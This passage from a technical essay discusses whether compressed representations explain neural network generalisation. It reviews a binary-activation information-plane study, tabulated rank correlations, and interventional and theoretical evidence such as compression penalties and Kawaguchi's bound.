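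A network can have a small gap between training and test accuracy and still be inaccurate. If it gives every image the same output, that output carries no information about the input, and the gap is almost zero because the network does about equally badly on training and new images. Even a valid bound on the gap therefore doesn't show that compression improves accuracy, since a network can also compress by discarding information needed to recognise the class.

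### A test with binary activations

Maximilian Nothnagel and Bernhard Geiger studied this question in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (May 2026). Each neuron they measured outputs 0 or 1, so a layer of $d$ neurons has at most $2^d$ output patterns, and its mutual information with the input, $I(X;T)$, is finite. The network is deterministic, so $I(X;T)$ equals the entropy of the patterns, which one can estimate by counting how often each pattern occurs.

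Counting patterns works only for narrow layers, because in wide layers nearly every image has its own pattern. About 800 validation examples are enough for a layer of seven neurons, and 10,000 are enough for ten. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that earlier work on binary networks included layers of 20 neurons, which have about a million possible patterns. Even all 70,000 MNIST images are too few for a reliable estimate at that width.

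They trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 experiments, on the 12-bit task from 2017, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each network trained for 3,000 epochs, and many of the experiments varied the strength of weight decay. To measure compression, they compared the highest information during training with the average over the last 50 epochs. Compression occurred on every dataset, and in a large majority of the experiments the information fell by at least 25%. In one MNIST network the information ended slightly above 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had nearly collapsed to one pattern per digit.

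These falls don't closely match the two phases of the original theory. In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plot, the information was highest in the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. They suggest that small random starting weights already produce varied binary patterns, whereas in an ordinary network such weights produce small outputs that fall into a few bins. In a CIFAR-10 network with only 53% accuracy, most of the compression came early, before the layer had gained much information about the label.

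The next table gives rank correlations between validation accuracy and the last hidden layer's final information about the input. Negative values mean that more compressed networks tended to be more accurate.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.64 |
| LeNet-5 with other layer widths | – | – | 0.49 |
| Layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons | −0.76 | −0.36 | – |
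| Layers of 50, 10 and 10 neurons | 0.38 | 0.77 | – |
| Bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.86 | – |
| Hourglass | 0.78 | 0.60 | – |

Across all the layers analysed, 12 of 19 correlations were significantly positive and four were significantly negative. On the 2017 task that the theory started from, more information was associated with higher accuracy in all four layers, although two were too wide for reliable estimates.

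Very narrow layers explain some of the positive correlations. The bottleneck and hourglass networks each contain one layer of 2 to 10 neurons. Two binary neurons can form only four patterns, too few to separate ten classes, so the narrowest networks lose information about both the input and the label. Strong weight decay can have a similar effect. In the network with layers of 50, 10 and 10 neurons on Fashion-MNIST, both accuracy and information fell once weight decay passed a certain strength. But in the 1,024-neuron network on MNIST, stronger weight decay raised the information and lowered the accuracy.

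The study therefore counts against the claim that compressed representations generally classify new images better. It doesn't test the bounds above, because it compares information with accuracy rather than with the generalisation gap. It also provides little evidence about convolution, because only the fully connected hidden layers in the LeNet-5 networks were binary. The convolutional layers kept real-valued outputs, so the study didn't measure how much information they lost.

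### Correlation, intervention and proof

Correlations across trained networks can't show that compression causes generalisation, because a third factor may influence both. *Learning is Forgetting* finds that larger language models, including one with 7 billion weights, compress their input late in training, while a model with 1 billion weights doesn't get close to optimal compression. But larger models may perform better for many reasons other than compression. Westphal and colleagues report a correlation of −0.79 between the generalisation gap and a synergy measure in ResNets with 20 to 110 layers. The measure reflects how much predictions depend on the combination of an image and its random crop or flip. Depth could affect both the gap and the synergy measure.

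Interventions are more informative. Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 small networks to sort points on a plane into five classes, while holding an estimate of $I(X;T)$ at about half its usual value. The generalisation gap still varied between networks, so the amount of compression alone did not determine how well they generalised. The sum of the two terms in their bound had a correlation of only 0.41 with the gap.

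Another intervention is to add a compression penalty to the training objective and measure whether accuracy improves. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) did this for a ResNet-18 that learned from CIFAR-100 images without labels. During this pretraining, a small extra network called a projection head, which is normally discarded afterwards, processes the ResNet's output. Limiting the information that passes through the head raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 72.31% to 72.88%. Restricting the head to discrete outputs gave 73.27%, and capping the number of its features that can be active at once gave 73.48%. The first gain is 57 of 10,000 test images, which differences between training runs might produce. The penalty also compresses the discarded head, so the experiment doesn't show that the retained representation benefits from containing less information.

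Adilova and colleagues trained networks with a compression penalty on the representation itself. The networks with a weaker penalty were more accurate and retained more information about the input. But the team included slightly overfitted and underfitted models because the amount of information hardly varied without them.

*Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) derives such a penalty from a generalisation bound, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies one to a layer that represents named concepts. Even a clear gain in accuracy would be hard to attribute to compression, because these penalties usually also add noise or encourage simpler outputs. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues cite an argument by Amjad and Geiger that earlier gains came from such side effects. A fairer test would compare networks with equal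 training error and equally tight clusters but different amounts of built-in noise, and therefore different amounts of information.

A proof avoids the problem of hidden common causes, but only within its assumptions. Kawaguchi's theorem guarantees a small generalisation gap whenever both of its terms are small relative to the number of examples. It doesn't show that ordinary training makes them small, and nobody can yet measure either term in a large CNN reliably enough to check.
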